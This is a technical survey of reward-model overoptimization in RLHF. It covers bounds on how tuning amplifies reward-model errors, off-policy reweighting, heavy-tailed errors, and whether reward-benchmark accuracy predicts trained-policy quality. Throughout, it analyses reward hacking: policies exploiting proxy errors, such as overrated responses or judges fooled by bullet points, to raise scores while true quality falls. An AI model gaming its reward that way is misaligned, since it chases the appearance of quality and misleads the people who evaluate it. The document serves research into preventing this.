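The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. In the constructed case, the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. This makes average proxy reward equal to average gold reward, so a larger budget cannot reduce average gold reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that make poorer use of their data.

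### The 70-billion-parameter test

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained Qwen3 proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model and used the proxy to choose the best of n. They recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, then checked which function of M best fit these peaks. The table gives R², the share of variation that each function explains, for the 0.6-billion proxy with noiseless labels.

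| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The result clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it hardly distinguishes √log M from log M, because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. If both are scaled to start and end at the same values, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better by a small but statistically significant margin, though log M fitted the 0.6-billion proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. The overall pattern held even when random labelling changed about a third of the labels.

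In this experiment, larger datasets always covered more prompts. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of topics, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

The budget rule is still untested. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do, and they analysed how high the peak was rather than whether it moved outward with log M. They also didn't train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which imitates ideal RLHF but can't go beyond 9 nats with 8,192 samples.

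That matters because K in the theorem is the least KL divergence that could produce a given gain, and reinforcement learning uses much more. A limit of 8 nats would be reasonable for best-of-n with the data in the table's first row. The same limit would probably have ended the PPO runs by Wolf and colleagues long before the peak, since gold reward in those runs collapsed only beyond about 200 nats.

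## Why reward-model errors grow with distance, and when they do not

A reward model can correctly score nearly everything the reference model writes and still cause training to fail badly. Suppose that for some prompt the reference model gives one bad response a probability of 0.001. The response has a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it at 0.7. The reward model correctly scores every other response at 0.

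At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the bad response's probability by exp(7), or about 1,100, before normalization. After normalization, that probability is 1.097 / (1.097 + 0.999), or 52%, at a KL divergence of only 2.9 nats.

| β | Share of the bad response | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.1% | 0 nats | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 0.08 nats | 0.02 | −0.03 |
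| 0.14 | 13% | 0.5 nats | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.9 nats | 0.37 | −0.52 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 6.9 nats | 0.70 | −1.00 |

Before tuning, the error is hard to detect. If the reference model writes both responses in every test pair, only about 0.2% of pairs include the bad response, so misjudging all of them lowers the reward model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 pairs has a 14% chance of containing no such pair. After tuning at β = 0.1, half of all pairs compare the bad response with an ordinary one, and the reward model gets every one of those wrong.

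True quality falls from the start here because all the other responses are equally good. If they differed in quality, the policy would first gain from the correct scores, and true quality would rise before falling, as it usually does.

### How far tuning can amplify an error

Let e be the reward model's score for a response minus its true reward, and let w be the response's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. The average error on the tuned model's responses equals the average of w · e over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

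|average error on the tuned model| ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average of e²),

with both averages on the right taken over the reference model's responses. The average of w² equals 1 + χ², where χ² (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of distance between distributions:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1, over responses y written by π.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this inequality to bound the reward model's average error as the policy shifts. The average error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution. In the example at β = 0.1, χ² is 273, which gives a factor of 16.6. The root-mean-square error before tuning is 0.054, so the bound is 0.89. The actual average error is also 0.89, because the policy has shifted almost exactly in the direction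 of the error.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² grows much faster. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1).

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | Largest possible amplification, √(1 + χ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 2.9 |
| 256 | 4.55 nats | 11 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 nats | 64 |

With any method, the factor is at least exp(KL/2), which is 148 at 10 nats. Tang, Chen and He assume rewards between 0 and 1, so an error can't exceed 1. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound becomes useless at about 200 samples, or 4.3 nats, and PPO runs often go much farther. The bound shows how a small error can become large, but not how large it will be in a real run. Developers also can't compute the bound directly, because preference labels don't reveal the true reward.

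Wahi gives a bound that uses KL divergence instead. If all errors lie within a range of width M, tuning can change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). At 0.02 nats the bound is a tenth of M, but at 2 nats it equals M, which is already the largest change possible.

A change in prompts can amplify errors too. Suppose coding questions make up 5% of the prompts in the preference data but 20% of the prompts in use. Before any tuning, the prompt factor is √(0.2²/0.05 + 0.8²/0.95), or about 1.21. Tang, Chen and He prove that the overall factor is at most the prompt factor times the largest response factor for any prompt.

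They recommend collecting preference data closer to what the tuned model writes, and the formula shows how much this could help. If the tuned model wrote a tenth of the reward model's training responses, no response could be more than ten times as probable under the tuned model as in the training data. The factor could not exceed √10, or about 3.2, however far the tuned model had moved. The reward model would still have to learn from the new labels, because its root-mean-square error would now include its errors on the tuned model's responses.

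The measured distance can also be too low, because training code often caps each response's log-ratio to keep the KL estimate stable. In the opening example, the bad response's log-ratio is 6.3 nats, so a cap of 5 would lower the measured divergence from 2.9 nats to 2.3.

### Why unlimited data from the reference model may not help

More comparisons of the reference model's responses should reduce the reward model's error on those responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model can still be wrong once the policy writes different responses. They assume that no reward model can match human preferences exactly, so training finds the closest approximation on the responses in the data. A different approximation would be closest on the policy's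 new responses.

Suppose the true reward is 4x − x², where x is the response's length in hundreds of words, so the ideal length is 200 words. The reward model can only learn a fixed number of points per word. If the reference model writes about 100 words, raters favour slightly longer responses, and the reward model learns that another 100 words are worth about 2 points. RLHF then pushes the length past 200 words. At 300 words, each extra word lowers the true reward by about as much as it raises the reward model's score. Collecting more comparisons of 100-word responses would not fix this error, because they would lead to the same estimate.

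With unlimited data, a reward model that could represent the whole curve would avoid this problem, because the reference model gives every response some probability. Real reward models are far more flexible than one that assigns a fixed score per word, but they learn from limited data that may contain no 300-word responses. In practice, it is hard to tell whether an error comes from the reward model's limited flexibility or its limited data.

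### Reweighting the old comparisons

To avoid collecting new labels, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and multiply each pair's loss by

[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] · [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

Pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate get more weight. With enough data, the weighted pairs give the same result as new pairs from the current policy.

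In the opening example, about two in 1,000 old pairs include the bad response. At β = 0.1, each of these pairs gets a weight of 250, while a pair of ordinary responses gets 0.23, so about two of every 1,000 labels carry about two-thirds of the total weight. If the sample contains no pair with the bad response, reweighting cannot reveal the error.

Weights vary much more for long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of e^100 into about 1.1, so the loss is nearly the same as without weights. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, and each time reset the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the pairs and measure win rates against the dataset's responses.

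| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others use one. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

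Most of the gain seems to come from moving the reference point. In a separate comparison with Pythia 1B, standard RLHF reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and also retraining the reward models reached 71.7%. Retraining added 4.2 points in a single run, while standard RLHF varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Stronger weights, up to a power of 0.03, did not consistently help. The experiments support the staged procedure better than they support the theory behind the weights.

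Moving the reference point shouldn't help if training reaches its optimum each time. A second round with the same reward model multiplies every probability by exp(r/β) again, which is the same as halving β. In the opening example, this would raise the bad response's share from 52% to 99.9%. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also reports better results from moving the reference point than from weakening the penalty. It attributes the improvement to the penalty, which keeps the policy near a region where the reward model worked well in the previous round. Both papers found that training longer between moves gave a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence. The results evidently depend on the path training takes as well as on its optimum.

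The reweighting also requires knowing the probability of every training response under the model that wrote it. That rules out many public preference datasets, which mix responses from several models.

### Proxies that correlate with true reward

Developers rarely know where a reward model's errors are, but they may have some idea of how well it tracks true quality overall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward on the reference model's responses. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference model.

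A high correlation does not prevent this. Suppose the true rewards of the ordinary responses in the opening example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward model still scores these responses perfectly. The correlation between its scores and the true rewards is then 0.87. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the bad response 40% of the time, and the average true reward falls from about 0 to −0.34.

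Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference model,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The proof standardizes both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference model's responses, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² on those responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, tuning can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any further gain in proxy reward must come from true reward.

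The table applies this to the optimal RLHF policy when the proxy reward is normally distributed and r = 0.9. The last column shows the actual gain if the two rewards are jointly normal.

| KL divergence | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 nats | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 nats | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1.125 nats | 1.5 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| 2 nats | 2.0 | −1.32 | 1.80 |

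The guarantee holds only up to about 1.4 nats because it must cover the worst case, in which the reward model's errors fall exactly on the outputs the policy is moving toward. If the errors are well behaved, true reward keeps rising far beyond that distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, because χ² penalizes responses that were rare under the reference model much more heavily. With a χ² penalty, the optimal policy's weights rise linearly with reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example with varying ordinary responses, if training raises the average proxy reward by 0.1 under a KL penalty, the bad response reaches a share of 6%, which cancels out the improvement in true reward. For the same proxy gain under a χ² penalty, its share is 1%, and true reward rises by about 0.08.

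The measured advantage of the χ² penalty over the KL penalty is much smaller. In an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five seeds. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), though larger than that of the χ² runs (0.07). Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer can't observe. They did not train on the larger model because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

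Distance is harder to control for agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For such tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the situations the agent reaches as well as changes in its individual choices. When a chatbot gives a single response, the two penalties are the same.

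### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

A KL budget limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, but only if extreme rewards are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the limit disappears when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t on a fraction 1/t³ of the reference model's responses, for any t above 1. The error on those responses averages 1.5t. If tuning raises their share to 10/t, they add 15 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is.

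| Threshold t | Share under the reference model | Share under the tuned model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

In the last row, the tuned model writes almost the same responses as before, so its true quality has hardly changed. A developer would see a huge rise in reward at almost no distance from the reference model. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55.

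Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Among responses with proxy scores above 5, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to 1. Average quality levels off at about 1, however strongly training favours high scores. The paper gives this limit as 0, but with either value, further optimization does not greatly improve quality.

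Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards are heavy-tailed in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and another with 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the 7-billion model's rewards looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, its results were ambiguous, while the smaller model's rewards looked normal. A search for high-scoring strings found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

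These tests are encouraging, but they measured rewards instead of errors, and 16,000 samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000. A reward confined to a fixed range, such as a probability, can't have heavy tails. It can still lead to overoptimization, as in the opening example, where no score is more extreme than 0.7. Kwa and colleagues think overoptimization with light-tailed rewards happens because errors and true quality are related. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

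### An error on a response that is already common

Common errors can also do harm. Wahi compares two faulty proxies in a model with only five possible outputs, which allows exact calculation.

| Output | Probability under the reference model | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
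| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The average true reward starts at 0.31. These values determine the optimal policy at each strength of the KL penalty.

| β | True reward with A | KL with A | True reward with B | KL with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.23 nats | 0.26 | 0.06 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 nats | 0.20 | 0.22 nats |
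| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.69 nats | 0.15 | 0.39 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.66 nats | 0.09 | 0.47 nats |

True reward rises and then falls with proxy A, but with proxy B it falls from the start, and most of the drop occurs within the first half nat of divergence. Limiting divergence would not make training on proxy B worthwhile, because even the smallest step lowers true reward.

A longer move can reduce the average error if it leads away from outputs the proxy overrates. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely, and the proxy overrates one of them by 1, so the average error is 0.33. A policy that moves 0.28 nats from the reference model, away from the overrated output, lowers the average error to 0.15, while one that moves only 0.013 nats, towards that output, raises it to 0.40.

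The χ² bound is consistent with these results because it multiplies distance by the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs, which is 0.13 for proxy A and 0.64 for proxy B. Testing the proxies on pairs of different outputs from the reference model would reveal B's errors, since B orders only 21% of the pairs correctly. Proxy A would pass with 94%, although it too becomes harmful farther from the reference model. Common errors can be harder to catch in practice. If raters overvalue long answers, for example, the test labels will contain the same mistake as the reward model.

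### A judge that stayed accurate during training

In some runs the reward stays accurate while the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, to train Qwen3-1.7B to solve mathematics problems. The reward came from a 27-billion-parameter judge that estimated the probability that the final answer was correct, without access to the answer key. They calibrated the judge once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and left it unchanged after that.

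Training ran for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 answers against the key, so they could measure the judge's error on the policy's own responses throughout training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers and did not drift upward. The typical gap between the judge's stated probability and the actual share correct was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same model but using ordinary next-token probabilities.

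The policy also improved, with its accuracy on the MATH500 test rising from 72.2% to 76.8%. Using the answer key as the reward gave almost the same result (76.9%), while random rewards raised accuracy only to 72.8%.

The judge had several advantages. It was about 16 times the size of the policy, so the policy may not have been able to write wrong answers that fooled it. It also had to decide a question with a definite answer, unlike a choice between two helpful replies. The run lasted only 100 steps, so the policy may not have moved far from its reference model. Agnihotri and Kapoor used one random seed and tested only mathematics.

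When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained instead on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The likely cause is the change in problems, since the calibration answers covered mixed difficulty and most answers here were wrong. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout, which suggests the policy had not learned to exploit it. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but have not yet tested this.

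## Whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model

Developers choose a reward model before they know which of its errors the policy will learn to exploit. The direct test is to train a policy with each candidate and compare the results. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this test expensive and noisy, because the outcome also depends on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of compute and many other settings. Benchmarking a reward model takes only one scoring pass, so developers often compare candidates by benchmark accuracy instead.

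### How the benchmarks are built

Each prompt in *RewardBench* has two responses that differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug in code or a wrong fact. *RewardBench 2* covers six areas, which are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of its prompts come from real chatbot conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* tests precise instructions by adding a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and using a program to check which responses obey it. Prompts in the ties subset, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A reward model does well on this subset if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

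The overall score is an unweighted average of the scores in six areas, so the 102 tie prompts count as much as the 495 prompts about staying on topic. The best model in the paper scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Two reward models with the same average can therefore have different weaknesses.

A developer who picks the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy assumes that it will order the policy's responses about as well as it orders the benchmark's, and that better ordering produces a better policy. The second assumption can be false even when the ordering is perfect.

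### Doubts in 2024

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold reward from optimizing a policy against the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

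The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate it for best-of-n. But their reward models differed mainly in label noise. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and base models, so accuracy probably predicts less about them.

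The best test pairs also depended on the optimizer. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the pairs set a medium-quality response against a poor one, and for PPO when they set one of the best responses against a medium-quality one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy produces better responses and the reward model must distinguish good responses from mediocre ones. Generating the test pairs with the policy's starting model instead of a mix of models did not consistently make accuracy more informative.

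They also worked out what accuracy would imply if a proxy's errors were pure noise. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. They solved the resulting equations numerically, but the answer has a simple form. If the proxy orders a share a of random pairs correctly, the share of any rise in proxy reward that reflects true reward is

sin²(180° · (a − ½)).

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
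|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In this model, true reward never falls as long as accuracy is above 50%. In the best-of-n experiments, true reward hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly all the proxies with another, even though some of these proxies had similar accuracy. The errors in the experiments were therefore not just independent noise, and accuracy did not show which proxies had the more damaging errors.

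Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions.

The evidence for this claim is thin, and it does not establish that higher accuracy is harmful. The most accurate reward models reached 69% on relevance, 77% on factuality and 70% on completeness. The separate models that judged the finished policies were barely more accurate, at 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. Noise could also produce the same pattern, since the most accurate of 20 equally useful reward models would produce the top-rated policy only one time in 20.

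### Where benchmark scores predict well

Some later evidence was more favourable. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. It scores reward models on people's choices between chatbot answers on the public site Chatbot Arena, and on correct and incorrect answers to five existing tests, including MATH and the science test GPQA. To check the benchmark, they tuned models by DPO with different reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Reward models that did well on the benchmark tended to produce models that people preferred.

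*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., February 2026) pointed out that this check covers only offline training, in which the policy can learn the mistakes in the reward model's labels but can't search for new ones.

*RewardBench 2* tested best-of-n on a much larger scale. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference tuning, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models chose one. Across seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics subset predicted the quality of the chosen mathematics and coding responses especially well.

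Best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats from the reference model, so this test covers only a short distance. The test also uses a fairly weak generator, because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference and the results became harder to interpret.

### The same benchmark with PPO

The developers used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, then averaged each trained model's scores on nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO. A version tuned with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3. The developers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs.

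| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones, built on Tulu | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

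Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points but the PPO results by only 1.2. The best PPO result came from the model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17, which is built on Llama, improved the policy by just 0.4 points.

The published scores also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models are included.

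| Correlation with benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 reward models | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three bad ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |

The benchmark appears to predict PPO results fairly well only when the bad reward models are included. Among the rest, reward models with higher scores led to worse results on average. Other benchmarks have the same problem. Across the same 14 reward models, the correlation with PPO results is −0.72 for the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations and −0.29 for its human-preference part.

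These values are negative because the five mismatched reward models had high benchmark scores but poor PPO results, not because accuracy does harm. The developers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that a reward model should share a lineage with its policy.

It is less clear why this matters. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models slightly favoured text from their own base model or its relatives. But the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses in the best-of-16 test, so they could evidently judge the policy's initial responses, at least on the test prompts. The problem seems to have arisen during training, perhaps as the policy began to write differently. The explanation remains uncertain because the comparison includes only three Llama-based reward models, all built on the same Llama model.

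*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It reports that benchmark accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, better than two earlier benchmarks of this kind. However, it compares only six reward models, too few to settle whether accuracy predicts the trained model's performance. Two unrelated rankings of six items would correlate at 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. The paper gives narrow error margins for each model's accuracy, but more test pairs can't make up for having so few reward models.

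### Two judges with nearly the same scores

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B and the specialist judge RRM-32B. Both write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. They used each to train Qwen3-8B with PPO under the same settings. Qwen3-8B earned +1 when the reward model preferred its response to one from another model, and −1 otherwise.

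The accuracy of the two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than a percentage point on all three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

To find out why, Lai and colleagues looked at the judges' reasons, since a judge can choose the right response for a bad reason. In their example, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and the judge prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could score higher by adding bullet points to unkind replies. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair and to check whether the judge's reasoning matched it.

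| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right for the wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Right for the wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human choices | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of a judge's correct choices that had faulty reasoning. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B made the correct choice with sound reasoning in 30.6% of all pairs, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

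Lai and colleagues call this stricter measure the fidelity score. Across all the judges they used for training, its correlation with the policy's final performance was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Across the six other judges, for which the paper gives exact policy scores, accuracy on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of 0.81 with policy performance, compared with 0.90 for fidelity. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations are about 0.65 for accuracy and 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts performance better, but its main advantage is that it flags the one disastrous judge. That is valuable, although one collapse is not enough to show how reliably it would flag others.

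The fidelity score also depends on a strong model to write and check the explanations. In a test on 53 examples, Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. The method doesn't work for an ordinary reward model that outputs only a number, because it gives no reasoning to check.

### Perfect accuracy with little to learn from

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these gaps by reward variance, the variance in reward across the current policy's responses to a prompt. If those responses all get nearly the same reward, training has little basis for favoring one over another.

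Suppose a policy writes responses A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. The true ranking is A, then B, then C.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | −1 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 100% | 0.0001 |

At the start, training moves the policy from B to A 50 times more slowly with the second reward model. Rescaling the rewards to the same range wouldn't fix this, because both reward models already use the full range from −1 to 1. In the second, nearly all of that range separates A and B from a response that the policy hardly ever writes. A KL penalty adds to the difference. With β = 0.1, perfect training makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B with the first reward model, but only 1.2 times as likely with the second.

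*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. That is an extreme case, and if the true reward rises quickly under an inaccurate reward model, overoptimization may soon follow.

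The variance depends on what the policy writes, so the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. For example, a policy that often wrote C would get a strong signal from the second reward model. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy. The variance does not affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores and picks A over B whether the gap is 1 or 0.02.

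### How a mediocre response can trap training

Low variance slows training even when the reward model makes no mistakes, and some mistakes make training faster. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) shows how a wrong score can help a policy find the best response.

Suppose a model writes the best response to a prompt 1% of the time and a mediocre one 20% of the time. The other 79% is spread over many bad responses, each rare. The true rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the bad ones, so the model's average reward is −0.62.

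Assume that training can adjust each response separately. The model has an internal score for each response, called a logit, which it turns into a probability. Training by policy gradient, the approach behind PPO, raises a response's logit at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward).

For the best response this is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016. For the mediocre one it is 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, which is 17 times as fast. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the best response becomes less likely, despite having the highest reward.

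Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. Then only the best response scores above average. The table shows both cases over time, in arbitrary units and without a KL penalty.

| Training time | Best response, correct scores | True reward, correct scores | Best response, mediocre one underrated | True reward, mediocre one underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.62 | 1% | −0.62 |
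| 10 | 0.16% | 0.59 | 1.3% | −0.63 |
| 100 | 0.008% | 0.79 | 99% | 0.98 |

With correct scores, the policy improves quickly and then gets stuck on the mediocre response. With the wrong score, it barely changes at first but eventually reaches the best response, so the error helps only if training runs for long enough.

With correct scores, best-of-16 returns the best response 15% of the time and the mediocre one 83% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.79. If the reward model gives the mediocre response the same score as the bad ones, the average falls to −0.39. The same mistake can therefore make a reward model better for a long reinforcement learning run and much worse for best-of-n.

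Shang and colleagues prove that, when the scores are correct, the delay can still be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. In a real language model, responses share weights, so learning a mediocre response that resembles the best one may help the model reach the best one. If the two responses have opposed features, learning the mediocre one can make the delay worse.

A similar trap appeared in experiments with a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at first, giving half the reward for meeting one of them could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that met both sometimes taught it both, but not always, and in some cases partial rewards worked better.

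### Counting only the mistakes that matter

Shang and colleagues sort a reward model's mistakes into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Giving a bad response the highest score is clearly harmful. Giving it a moderately high score can also be harmful, because the policy may get stuck producing it. A mistake is usually benign if the response still scores below the policy's current average, since training then tends to make that response less likely.

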